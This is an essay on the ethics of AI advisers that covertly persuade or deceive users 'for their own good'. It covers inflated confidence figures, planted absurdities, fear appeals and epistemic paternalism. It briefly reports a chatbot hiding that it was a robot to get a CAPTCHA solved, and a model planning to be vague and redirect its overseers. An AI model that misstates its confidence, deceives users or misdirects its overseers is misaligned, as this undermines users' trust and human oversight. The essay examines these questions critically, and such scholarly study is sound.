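# The Ethics of Covert Persuasion and Deception by AI Advisers

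## What counts as covert persuasion by an AI adviser

An AI adviser is a system that people consult for information, a recommendation or a second opinion before making their own decision. Today it is usually a chatbot built on a large language model. How it selects, orders and words its advice affects what people believe. A persuasion pattern is a repeatable way of making these choices to change what the user believes or does. It is covert when the user does not know, at the time, that it is there or how it works. Most writing on the subject deals with harmful uses, such as fraud, propaganda and products that keep people hooked. Influence that helps the user is harder to judge. Some experiments suggest that advisers that mislead or manipulate can leave people with more correct answers, and philosophers disagree about whether such a gain could justify influence that users neither knew of nor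 agreed to.

Suppose a user has read that cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat as long as one reheats it properly. The claim is false, because reheating kills bacteria but does not destroy a toxin that some of them may already have made. The user asks an assistant whether the claim is true. It might answer in any of these ways, all of which push towards the correct verdict:

- Overstated confidence: the assistant's own estimate is a 60% chance that the claim is false, and it shows the user 80%.
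- A planted absurdity: the assistant explains about the toxin but adds that the bacteria work night shifts and pay rent to the grains, so that the user grows suspicious and thinks the matter through.
- An appeal to fear: the assistant opens with a true report of a fatal poisoning, dwells on the symptoms and asks who else will be eating.
- Open questions: the assistant announces that it will ask before it answers, and then asks whether heat that kills bacteria also destroys what they have left behind.

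Researchers have tested techniques similar to several of these. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, displayed an AI's confidence as higher than it was, even where its real confidence matched its accuracy. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, wrote absurd and probing replies for people who were judging factual claims. The absurd reply about the noble gases called them "generous gases maintaining high-class stature". The probing reply to the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

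### Persuasion, deception, nudges

Rational persuasion influences a person through honest reasons and evidence that they can assess. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and an adviser that only talks can seldom coerce anyone. Manipulation usually means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

Overstated confidence looks like rational persuasion, since a probability is a reason to believe something. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case, in which someone suggests a trip to the beach and gives nice weather as the reason, although the weather is not nice. The listener reasons from something that merely looks like a reason, and Gabriel and colleagues doubt that this counts as rational persuasion.

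Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, whether through a false statement or a misleading true one. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) distinguishes this narrow sense from a broader one, in which hiding one's aims or means of influence is enough to count as deception. The difference matters for the planted absurdity. Nobody intends the user to believe that bacteria pay rent, so the statement doesn't deceive the user about rice. If the developers want the user to mistake it for a blunder, they intend a false belief about the adviser, which is deception in the narrow sense. If they only want to make the user vaguely uneasy, they deceive only in the broad sense.

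Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the word "nudge" for deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influence meant to improve people's decisions. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, and leaves out the 10% death rate, may be nudging the patient towards it. One defence of nudges is that some framing is unavoidable, since an adviser has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that this does not justify every deliberate use of framing. Passengers on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but a man is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

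### Rival accounts of manipulation

The main accounts of manipulation give different verdicts on the answers about rice.

| Manipulation as | Overstated confidence | Planted absurdity | Appeal to fear | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, if the purpose goes unnoticed | Not if the user sees the aim | No |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Only on a loose reading | No |
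| Trickery into a faulty mental state | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the fear exceeds the danger | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Disputed | No, unless they become nagging |
| Careless influence | Yes | Depends why developers chose it | Depends why developers chose it | No, if they serve to bring out reasons |

The best-known account of manipulation in writing on digital technology is hidden influence, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Overstated confidence fits this definition, because the user sees the 80% and has no way of finding the 60%. The absurdity fits less neatly, because it works only if the user notices it, and only its purpose stays hidden. Radim Belohrad, one of the philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, emphasizes this hidden purpose and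 argues that a manipulator projects intentions that differ from the real ones. On his account, there is little doubt that the absurdity is manipulative.

Klenk rejects hiddenness as a requirement for manipulation. In a case he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a target who saw through it would never have been manipulated, so whether the influencer's act was manipulation would depend on how perceptive the target was. If two users received the same inflated 80% and one had read about the practice, only the other would count as manipulated. This is less strange than Klenk makes it sound, since successful deception also depends on its target. But it is a reason not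 to use hiddenness to judge what the developer did, which was the same in both cases.

Influence that literally bypasses reason would be something like subliminal advertising as people imagine it, and nothing the assistant might reply about the rice is close to that. Overstated confidence gives the user a false premise to reason from, and the absurdity is meant to start the user reasoning. If "bypassing" covers every non-rational influence, the appeal to fear counts, but so do graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which are not obviously manipulative. Massimo Renzo's more recent version doesn't require that reason be bypassed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his manipulator exploits a person's own reasoning so that it falls short, which includes getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. A user who throws the rice away because a machine seemed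 80% sure is at least close to that case.

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception from beliefs to other states of mind. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make one of them fail to meet its standard. Overstated confidence gives the user a false belief about how far to rely on the advice. Whether fear meets the standard depends on its degree, since some unease about the rice is appropriate but a lasting terror of leftovers is not. The absurdity makes the user suspicious of the claim, which is warranted, but also of an adviser whose explanation was sound.

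Barnhill adds a condition that matters more for AI advisers than for the literature's usual examples, such as Iago and advertisers. The shortfall must be of a kind that is typically against the person's interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. A developer with data showing that an inflated 80% leads to better answers would say that this condition isn't met. But the shortfall only has to be of a kind that is typically harmful, and false beliefs about how far to trust a source seldom do people any good.

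Accounts of manipulation as pressure fit nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, where the influencer makes it unpleasant to refuse. An assistant that appeals to fear by describing a poisoning doesn't do this, because the harm it describes comes from the toxin, so on a strict reading it exerts no pressure. Joel Rudinow's definition is wider and includes playing on a supposed weakness. It would cover the appeal to fear if, for example, the assistant used stored information about the user's anxiety over food.

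Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- the influencer aims, by some method, to get a person to do, think or feel something; and
- the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

People can care that such reasons exist and still manipulate. Klenk observes that parents and paternalistic planners often do care, yet choose whatever works best. A developer who changes 60 to 80 does the same, since there is a good reason not to eat the rice but the number does not reveal it. To judge real cases, Klenk asks whether the designers would still have chosen the method if it had revealed no reasons. Developers are manipulating if they keep the absurdities merely because accuracy scores go up, but not if they would drop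 them unless users went on to find out about the toxin. Even the open questions are manipulative if their real function is to prolong the conversation. A good deal of ordinary selling is manipulation on this account, which Klenk accepts because he does not define manipulation as wrong.

Other philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will succeed. Barnhill advises applied ethicists to find the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Concealment and falsehood most often prompt the charge against AI advisers.

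### True statements and open techniques

Hiding and falsehood can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a speaker who wants to keep someone off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. Similarly, the report of the fatal poisoning contains nothing false but may give the user a false idea of how common such deaths are. Omission can also mislead. In response to the claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth American president, Sabouri and colleagues wrote a reply that correctly gave the years of his presidency but left out that he was the eighth.

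Influence can be exploitative even when it is open. Klenk borrows a case from Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival makes no secret of his aim. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses. Klenk's own digital example is an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

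Carroll and colleagues resist this conclusion because they think covertness is probably a prerequisite of manipulation. In their view, a person who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, and one who is aware but does not assent has been coerced. The recovering alcoholic fits neither description, because she never assented to her rival's campaign and could have refused the drink. An adviser that told a user prone to panic "I am going to frighten you now" would raise the same difficulty.

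### What the user may not know

Awareness of influence comes in degrees, as Gabriel and colleagues point out, and "the user did not know" can mean quite different things.

A person may not know that the adviser is an AI. Gabriel and colleagues recount a test in which a chatbot needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. Its written reasoning included the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot". Someone who opens an assistant to ask about rice knows it is an AI, so with advisers, the person is usually unaware of something else.

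The user may not know that the reply is meant to influence them. The 80% looks like a measurement, but the developers chose it for its effect. Or the user may expect influence without knowing the technique. Participants in the study by Sabouri and colleagues knew they could request advice, but the researchers labelled each pattern only with a number and a neutral picture of an animal, and did not explain the patterns beforehand.

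Finally, the user may not know whose goal the influence serves. Gabriel and colleagues describe a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for the user's health while also optimising for time spent in the app. Such an assistant could disclose every technique it used and still mislead the user about why it used them. They conclude that transparency supports rational persuasion only when it is full and non-selective. This demanding standard needs some limit, because no user can know everything about a system that its own designers do not fully understand. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can say, independently of context, which kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. For an adviser, ignorance of the aim, the technique or the beneficiary seems more relevant than ignorance of the network's details, because a user would need to know those three things to decide how far to rely on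 the advice.

### Where the patterns come from

People wrote some of these patterns themselves. Two members of Sabouri and colleagues' team composed the misleading, absurd and probing replies by hand, working from a correct Wikipedia passage for each claim. Vodrahalli and colleagues also inflated the AI's displayed confidence by design, but less directly. They trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to an AI's advice, then used it to work out how to alter the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In a system like that, the developer chooses a respectable goal and the calculation produces the distortion.

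*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that when developers combine the most persuasive choices of model, prompt, personalisation and further training, the AI makes about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than 6, and nearly 30% of the 22 are inaccurate. It is unclear whether the inaccuracies made the AI more persuasive. The study found no evidence that more inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

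Patterns also arise without anyone asking for them. Language models learn from human writing, and novels and the internet contain plenty of manipulation to imitate. Developers then commonly refine the models on human feedback, where people rate the answers and training strengthens whatever earns approval. But raters approve of what seems right to them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong, because an authoritative tone fools the rater. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. An assistant could therefore come to sound 80% sure when the evidence supports only 60% confidence, without anyone having considered the matter.

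*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" to influence of this kind. It comes with friendliness and ease of use, which developers pursue for ordinary reasons, and users contribute to it by treating a fluent machine like a person. This position paper offers no new data, but it describes a form of influence that a search for malicious designers would miss.

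### Whether manipulation needs an intention

If nobody chose the pattern, it is unclear who, if anyone, has manipulated the user. Even between people, it is unclear whether manipulation requires intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives, making them feel guilty without consciously meaning to.

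The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out several options for deciding whether machines manipulate. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that machines manipulate, or say that they manipulate in a looser sense. One can also follow Klenk and look for a lack of concern with how the influence works, or attribute the fault to a careless designer.

Carroll and colleagues offer a test of intent that avoids questions about machine minds. They say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This separates an intention from an incentive, which exists whenever a behaviour would raise the system's reward in training, even if the system never acts on it. Some systems have already met this test. The CAPTCHA chatbot wrote its plan down. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a transcript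 in which a model told to defend its goal at all costs reasoned that it should be vague and redirect its overseers' attention. An overconfident tone that is only a by-product of training would not meet the test, and so would not be deception, though it could still mislead.

Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, in which case all their influence would be careless. He based this doubt on the observation that most AI systems could not even comprehend causality. Current assistants routinely explain causes and reasons, so that observation no longer supports his doubt, but it remains debatable whether producing reasons amounts to aiming to reveal them.

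Machine intention matters less to the ethics of AI advisers than the literature might suggest. Developers choose the training target and can measure the system's effects on users, so a developer who keeps an overconfident assistant in service after seeing those measurements does so by choice. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers.

### Three views of influence that helps

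Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to give a manipulative answer, especially when the user ends up right about the rice. Some hold that better judgement can justify covert influence, because true belief is the ultimate aim of inquiry. Others hold that manipulation wrongs users even when it leaves them better informed, because it treats them as mechanisms to operate rather than people to reason with. On a third view, consent or openness decides the matter, so a pattern of influence is acceptable if users agreed beforehand to influence of that kind, or if its developers could openly state and defend it to them.

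## The view that better judgements can justify covert influence

Suppose the developers of the rice assistant find that users give its advice too little weight, and that an inflated 80% leads more of them to the right verdict than an honest 60% does. They could defend the inflated figure as follows:

1. People judge badly in predictable ways.
2. Telling people about these errors does not stop the errors.
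3. A covert correction would leave people with more true beliefs than they would form without it, and more than any open method would give them.
4. The correction harms no interest of theirs that outweighs this gain.
5. The correction is therefore permissible, even though people have not agreed to it.

Experiments can test the first three premises, but the fourth depends on what people have an interest in besides the truth. The argument also rests on the assumption that true beliefs are worth having. Many of its defenders hold a stronger view, veritism, according to which true belief is the ultimate goal of inquiry and everything else, including understanding, matters only as a means to it.

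Philosophers call this sort of influence epistemic paternalism. *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority* (Croce 2018) sets out Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, on which a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant to improve what they believe, know or understand. An intervention that fails is still paternalistic, because the third condition concerns only its purpose. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, would replace "without consulting them" with "without their consent", since someone who asks, hears "no" and goes ahead anyway is surely being paternalistic. Jackson adds that the interference must be intentional. An assistant that sounds overconfident only as a by-product of training is therefore not a case of epistemic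 paternalism, even if its tone improves users' answers.

### Jurors and doctors

Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with an example from American courts. Rules of evidence sometimes keep relevant facts, such as a defendant's past crimes, from jurors because jurors are likely to give them too much weight. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes Goldman as saying that these rules protect jurors from their own "folly", just as parents keep dangerous toys away from children. The general principle is that someone who controls another person's evidence may withhold some of it if doing so makes that person more likely to believe the truth. Goldman saw the same principle in health classes, which do not give drug pushers equal time, and in rules against deceptive advertising.

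Goldman attached conditions to this. Croce reports that Goldman requires grounds for believing that the person who interferes is an expert, meaning someone who has true answers to the main questions in a field or can find them. According to Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, Goldman also accepted that the power of whoever is in control, the scope of that control and the rights of citizens limit what is legitimate.

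The courtroom is an imperfect model for an AI adviser. Pritchard notes that the rules mainly benefit the defendant, not the jurors whose evidence the judge restricts. Bernal and Axtell point out that people who take on a role such as juror accept that others will withhold some information from them. The rules are also public, and the judge who applies them tells the jurors nothing false. Goldman's example shows that people can judge better with less evidence, but it gives much weaker support for a company showing a false number to people who never took on such a role.

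Ahlstrom-Vij's book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) builds on research into biased thinking and overconfidence. A typical case is a health department that requires doctors to use statistical prediction models because doctors overestimate their clinical abilities. Merely recommending the models might achieve little, since doctors who overrate their judgement would also overrate their ability to tell when a model is wrong. *Esoteric Reliabilism* later drew on findings that a commitment to forming beliefs reliably can backfire, because it leads people to second-guess rules of thumb that work well. If that is right, urging users to be more accurate could make their beliefs less accurate.

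This is some evidence for the second premise, but it does not support secrecy, because the doctors know they have to use the model. When advice and warnings fail to correct a bias, an institution can often respond with an open requirement or a better procedure. A defender of covert influence has to show that these would fail too.

Ahlstrom-Vij holds that an intervention is legitimate if it meets two conditions:

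- The burden-of-proof condition: those who want to interfere can show evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives.
- The alignment condition: their other reasons, such as moral or practical ones, also favour interfering or at least do not count against it.

The word "everyone" makes the burden of proof heavy. Suppose the assistant considers each of 100 claims 60% likely to be false, and 60 of them are false. Suppose also that users on their own are right half the time, whether or not the assistant is right. If the assistant shows 80% instead of 60%, users follow its advice on 40 claims where they would otherwise have trusted themselves. They are then right on 24 of those 40 instead of 20, because 12 of their answers change from wrong to right and eight change from right to wrong. Someone who asks the assistant hundreds of questions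 will probably benefit overall, but someone who asks only about the rice may not.

The alignment condition is also demanding, and too much so according to Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*. Bullock describes a woman, Daphne, who fears her child could be born with Tay-Sachs disease. She takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant and then decides she does not want to know the result. Her doctor knows she does not carry the trait. The alignment condition forbids telling her because it would go against her wishes, but her relief would probably outweigh the harm.

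Bullock adds that competent adults have a claim to decide whether anyone interferes with them, and that this claim always counts against interfering with them for their own good. If so, no such intervention could satisfy the alignment condition. Bullock therefore prefers to weigh the goods against each other, as in the fourth premise above. Ahlstrom-Vij wanted to avoid such weighing because it is often unclear how to compare a gain in knowledge with a loss of some other kind.

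### From withholding to deceiving

Judges withhold evidence, but the inflated 80% is a false statement. Some teachers already deceive their students to help them learn. Bullock mentions a tutor who falsely warns of a surprise exam so that students revise more often. Bullock also mentions first teaching Newton's mechanics as a complete account of motion because this makes quantum mechanics easier to learn later. Physics students eventually learn, as part of the course, that Newton's account was incomplete, but no similar correction follows the inflated 80%.

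Designers of computer systems have made a more practical case. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan discuss deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of their examples is a 1960s telephone exchange that sometimes failed to put a call through and connected the caller to a wrong number instead. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. Another is a physiotherapy robot that misreports how much force patients are exerting, so that they push beyond what they believe are their limits. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin tested the idea in an experiment where a robot gave elderly people deceptive feedback for their own benefit.

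The callers got a smoother service but a false belief about their dialling, and the patients get better exercise but a false belief about their strength. Such cases suggest that deception can help people, but they do not bear on the third premise, that people end up with more true beliefs. The inflated 80% is unusual because it gives users a false belief about the adviser to give them a true one about the rice. A consistent veritist has to count both beliefs, and the false one may do more damage in the long run, since users will rely on their impression of the assistant's usual confidence when they ask it about other things.

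### Whether nudged beliefs are irrational

Epistemic nudges are meant to improve people's thinking by changing the context in which they form beliefs, without changing their evidence. For example, a health authority might say that 999 out of 1,000 people have no severe side effects from a vaccine, instead of saying that one in 1,000 does. The two statements are equivalent, but people who read the first tend to take a more favourable view of the vaccine. A belief that someone holds because of the wording or order of information seems irrational even if it is true, so the nudge may make their thinking worse. Miyazono (2023), in *Epistemic Libertarian Paternalism*, considers this the most urgent objection to epistemic nudges.

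Neil Levy denies that this is irrational. He argues that most nudges work by giving people reasons. An authority that chooses the positive wording implicitly recommends the vaccine, and it is sensible to take recommendations into account. Grundmann replies in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* that Levy overintellectualises how nudges work. Employees often stay in a default pension plan because changing it takes effort, whatever the default may suggest about their employer's opinion. Miyazono points out that the psychologists who studied these implicit recommendations claim only that the recommendations explain part of the effect. If they explained all of it, the wording would be evidence, and Levy would be defending something other than a nudge.

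Miyazono instead concedes that nudged beliefs are often irrational and argues that nudging can be legitimate all the same. Two conditions are together sufficient:

- The Veridicality Condition: the person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- The Not-More-Irrationality Condition: the person is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

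Unavoidable influences are the most likely to meet the second condition. Framing seems to be one of them, since people swayed by the positive version would probably have responded to the negative one too. Choosing the version that leads to the truth therefore doesn't make them any less rational. Neither condition is enough alone, because a nudge that meets only the first makes people right more often but also gives them more irrational beliefs, and one that meets only the second may do them no good. Miyazono leaves it to further experiments to show whether real nudges meet both.

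Among the answers about rice, the appeal to fear comes closest to a nudge of this kind, because the poisoning it describes is real and the assistant has to start with something. But the assistant does not have to dwell on the symptoms. Doing so fails the second condition unless a plain answer would leave the user just as irrational in some other way, such as complacent out of habit.

This defence does not cover the inflated 80%, because that figure changes the user's evidence and not just the context. The charge of irrationality does not apply either, but only because the fault lies in what the assistant told the user rather than in the user's reasoning.

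### Whether a nudged belief can be knowledge

Defenders of covert influence would like it to give people knowledge, since a belief that is merely true can be a lucky guess. Grundmann considers whether it can, using the case of a charismatic party leader who has committed a murder. The evidence is overwhelming and the court convicts him, but loyal party members refuse to believe it. The court's public relations manager, who knows that he is guilty, picks out ugly photographs of him and tells the story of the trial in a way that makes him seem suspicious. One party member, Mia, comes to dislike him and therefore believes that he did it. Grundmann asks whether she knows that he did it.

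Grundmann argues that Mia does have knowledge, given two assumptions. One is that knowledge is safe belief, meaning true belief from a method that could not easily have produced a false one. The other is that the method can include things outside the person's head. Believing the worst of people who look bad in photographs is not a safe method, because it would also lead Mia to condemn an innocent person who photographs badly. But if her method is to believe what this particular manager steers her towards, it may be very safe.

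To support the second assumption, Grundmann imagines that Bertrand Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from an old clock. On odd-numbered days of the month, a demon stops the clock at 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell forms a true belief every morning, but intuitively he knows the time only on even-numbered days, when the clock is running. Nothing about Russell explains the difference, so something about the clock must. Grundmann admits that not everyone shares this intuition.

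Nudging typically produces knowledge only if the nudger knows the subject, wants the other person to believe the truth, and nudges systematically and effectively. The other person must also have no unanswered good evidence against the belief. Philosophers who think that knowledge requires responding to evidence or exercising some skill will still deny that Mia gains knowledge this way, so Grundmann presents the result as conditional. Grundmann also treats whether anyone should nudge people in this way as a separate question.

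The rice assistant fails the first requirement because it does not know that the claim is false. It is only 60% sure, and an assistant that pushed users towards "false" at that level of confidence would mislead them four times in ten. Covert influence can at best pass on knowledge that the adviser already has. The second requirement is also harder for a company to meet than for the manager in the story, because the company would have to keep wanting users to believe the truth even if its owner or business model changed.

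### Being right and understanding why

Pritchard accepts that epistemic paternalism can be legitimate but thinks veritism gives it too narrow an aim. A child can learn from a parent that faulty wiring burned the house down, but to understand why it did, the child also needs some grasp of how faulty wiring causes fires. Understanding takes effort or skill, and Pritchard regards such achievements as part of a good life.

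Parents seem to want their children both to avoid false beliefs and to understand things for themselves. They may move a joke history book out of reach so that a child does not believe it, but they also guide the child towards good sources and let the child work out the answer. These aims can conflict, because hiding an awkward fact may keep someone from doubting something true but also from understanding the matter properly.

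The answers about rice differ a good deal in this respect. A user who throws the rice away because of the 80% figure may still leave pasta out the following night and reheat it. The open questions might lead the same user to learn about the toxin and so decide sensibly about the pasta too. The planted absurdity could do the same if it prompted the user to check. Pritchard would rate these two answers higher than would a veritist who counts only the judgement about the rice, though a veritist who also considers later judgements would count the one about the pasta.

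Fratantonio, in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, distinguishes improving someone's beliefs from making them a better inquirer. In one example, Jenny believes whatever she reads, whether in a history book or a fantasy novel, so her parents remove the fantasy novels. When she then learns from a history book that the Second World War ended in 1945, it seems right to say that she knows it. But she is still as gullible, and would believe the next fantasy novel she read. Fratantonio concludes that restricting people's evidence can give them true beliefs and even knowledge, but probably will not give them better habits of thought.

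Nudges might do better, although Daniella Meehan doubts it. She compares them to bubble wrap, which protects a vase without making it less fragile. She also argues that people who rely on nudges will become lazy thinkers, because their ability to reason will weaken from disuse. Fratantonio answers that some nudges get people to reason, and that researchers have not settled whether the effects of nudges last. Fratantonio also sees a tension in Meehan's position, since nudges that cannot improve people's habits should not be able to worsen them.

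This last reply is less convincing than it looks. An adviser that always supplies the right push could let a skill weaken through disuse even if it could never teach that skill, just as a plaster cast can cause a muscle to waste but could never strengthen it. The reply about lasting effects is stronger because it leaves the question to evidence, but a developer cannot get that evidence by measuring only the answers people give while the assistant is helping them.

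### The collapse into ordinary paternalism

A defender of epistemic paternalism also has to explain why it is good for people to have better beliefs. Bullock argues that there are two possible explanations and that both cause problems for the view.

One explanation of why better beliefs could justify paternalism is that they contribute to well-being. In that case, improving people's beliefs is one way of doing them good, and a separate doctrine of epistemic paternalism makes no more sense than "good night's sleep" paternalism. Because people are sometimes better off with false beliefs, this explanation also permits making their beliefs worse, which is the opposite of what the epistemic paternalist wants. Bullock gives several examples. Doctors deceive patients when they prescribe placebos, warnings about a medicine's side effects can bring those effects on, and an overly flattering view of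 oneself may help to prevent depression. Governments have exaggerated the dangers of drugs. If this kept people away from drugs and did no other harm, a paternalist who cares about well-being could not object that the claims were false.

The other explanation is that better beliefs are valuable in themselves, even if they make no one's life better. Bullock tests this by imagining that someone secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeper, who absorbs quantum mechanics without waking. The sleeper has no interest in the subject, and knowing it will make no difference to their life. Most people would think the sleeper has good reason to complain. Bullock infers that the gain in knowledge does not outweigh the intrusion on the sleeper's personal sovereignty, meaning their authority over decisions that mainly affect themselves. Bullock also thinks the complaint would be fair even from someone who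 had wanted to learn physics.

Pritchard proposes an intermediate position, a "modest" epistemic paternalism that promotes understanding for its own sake, but on the ground that understanding is part of a flourishing life. This probably does not escape the dilemma. Bullock's first explanation covers parts of well-being as well as means to it, so modest epistemic paternalism looks like ordinary paternalism aimed at improving people's understanding.

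Others accept that epistemic paternalism is a form of general paternalism. In a chapter summarised by Bernal and Axtell, Patrick Bondy defends it on those terms, holding that people's beliefs are worth improving because of the other goods that follow. Jackson observes that purely epistemic cases are very rare. Courts restrict what jurors hear mainly to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and schools care what children believe about drugs because they do not want them to take any.

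The developers of the rice assistant can accept the collapse too, because users who ask about leftovers presumably want to avoid food poisoning. But the developers now need to show that more correct answers do users some good, which is plausible for food safety and much less so for a trivia question such as whether Phil Knight founded ASICS. The truth also no longer limits what they may do. If more users stayed healthy when the assistant called all leftover rice deadly, the same reasoning would favour calling it deadly.

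### Who is fit to intervene

Goldman's answer was experts, but Croce argues that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary. In one example, a student is working through a famous, already solved mathematical problem to understand the solution. The supervisor, a brilliant but tactless mathematician, walks past and blurts out the answer. She means to help, and nobody knows the subject better, but she spoils the exercise.

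In another example, two experienced recruiters, Emma and Frank, are choosing among 200 applicants. Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women, so she removes the identifying details from the CVs before giving them to him. She is no more expert than he is, yet her intervention seems legitimate because she has seen what he needs. Croce adds that it would not be legitimate if she knew that Frank was suspicious of his colleagues and would lose trust in her.

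Croce requires three things of anyone who interferes with another person. They must be better placed than the other person on the matter in question, even if only because they lack a bias. Their judgement about how to interfere must come from using their abilities competently, not from luck. And they must be sensitive to what the other person needs and can use, with enough practical wisdom to notice when other considerations count against interfering.

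A language model may know far more than its users about bacteria and still do badly on the last requirement. Developers who inflate the displayed confidence usually choose an amount that works for users on average, but it makes the problem worse for those who already trust the assistant too much. A system that adapted to each user could avoid this, but it would need a record of how easily each person is led, which a manipulator would also want.

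Joshi raises a further difficulty for the paternalist in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. What a person should rationally believe depends on all of their evidence, and pieces of evidence interact in complicated ways. Changing one piece to correct one belief can therefore disturb others, and a paternalist would need to be unusually well placed to foresee this. For example, if an assistant seems 80% sure that reheated rice is dangerous and a person then discovers that it is, they also gain a reason to believe the assistant about medicines.

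Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, considers proposals to fight misinformation about Covid-19 by censorship and by denying some speakers a platform. Only governments, large corporations and social media companies could carry out such policies on the necessary scale, and they seem the least suited to controlling what the public can know. Aird calls epistemic paternalism "a sword without a hilt" because it might work but nobody can use it safely.

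Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel, in a chapter that Bernal and Axtell describe, argue that Facebook's efforts against fake news were paternalistic and morally permissible. A defender of covert influence might also say that adjusting a displayed percentage is a much smaller exercise of power than censorship. Each adjustment is smaller, but it is harder to notice. People can often find out that a platform has removed a speaker, but not that an assistant has inflated a figure.

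Goldman's judge has much power over what jurors hear, but the judge did not write the rules of evidence, lawyers for both sides can object to a ruling, and a higher court can overturn the verdict. A company that inflates its assistant's confidence, however, decides in private how far to go, and it normally holds the only data that could show whether users are better off.

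## The view that covert manipulation wrongs users even when it helps them

Even if the company's data showed that its inflated figure left every user better informed, many philosophers would say that the company had wronged them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if manipulation were wrong only because it harmed people, then manipulating someone for their own good would not be wrong at all, and hardly anyone defends that view. The explanation therefore has to rest on something other than harm: people's authorship of their own decisions, the respect they are due as reasoning beings, or the trust that an adviser invites.

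### Authorship of beliefs and choices

The argument from autonomy belongs above all to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, applies it to systems that adapt to each user. In outline, it runs:

1. People act autonomously when they act for reasons that they understand and could endorse as their own.
2. A hidden influence gets people to act for reasons that they do not understand and so cannot endorse.
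3. It therefore takes away part of their authorship of what they do, even if they end up doing the right thing.
4. Taking this from a competent adult is wrong, at least to some degree.

If someone asked the user why they threw the rice away, the user would say that the assistant was 80% sure. They could not mention that the developers had raised the figure because a higher one changes more minds.

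People may want to make their own choices even when someone else could choose well for them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote that he wanted to choose the furniture for his apartment, even though a decorator might do it better, because he wanted the apartment to reflect his own taste. He felt this more strongly about his career and how to live.

Scanlon's example also shows where the argument is weak. Nobody wants their beliefs about bacterial toxins to reflect their taste. People ask an assistant about them because they want a better-informed source to settle the matter. But they still have to decide how much to rely on the assistant, and the inflated figure interferes with that decision.

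Critics reply that users never had much authorship to lose, because every answer influences people through its wording and order, and few people reason as carefully as the argument seems to assume. The first point is the familiar defence of nudges, but it does not justify the inflated 80%, since no assistant has to report confidence that it lacks. As for the second, the argument requires only that users can give a roughly correct account of why they did something. A user who throws the rice away because it smells odd can give such an account without having reasoned about toxins.

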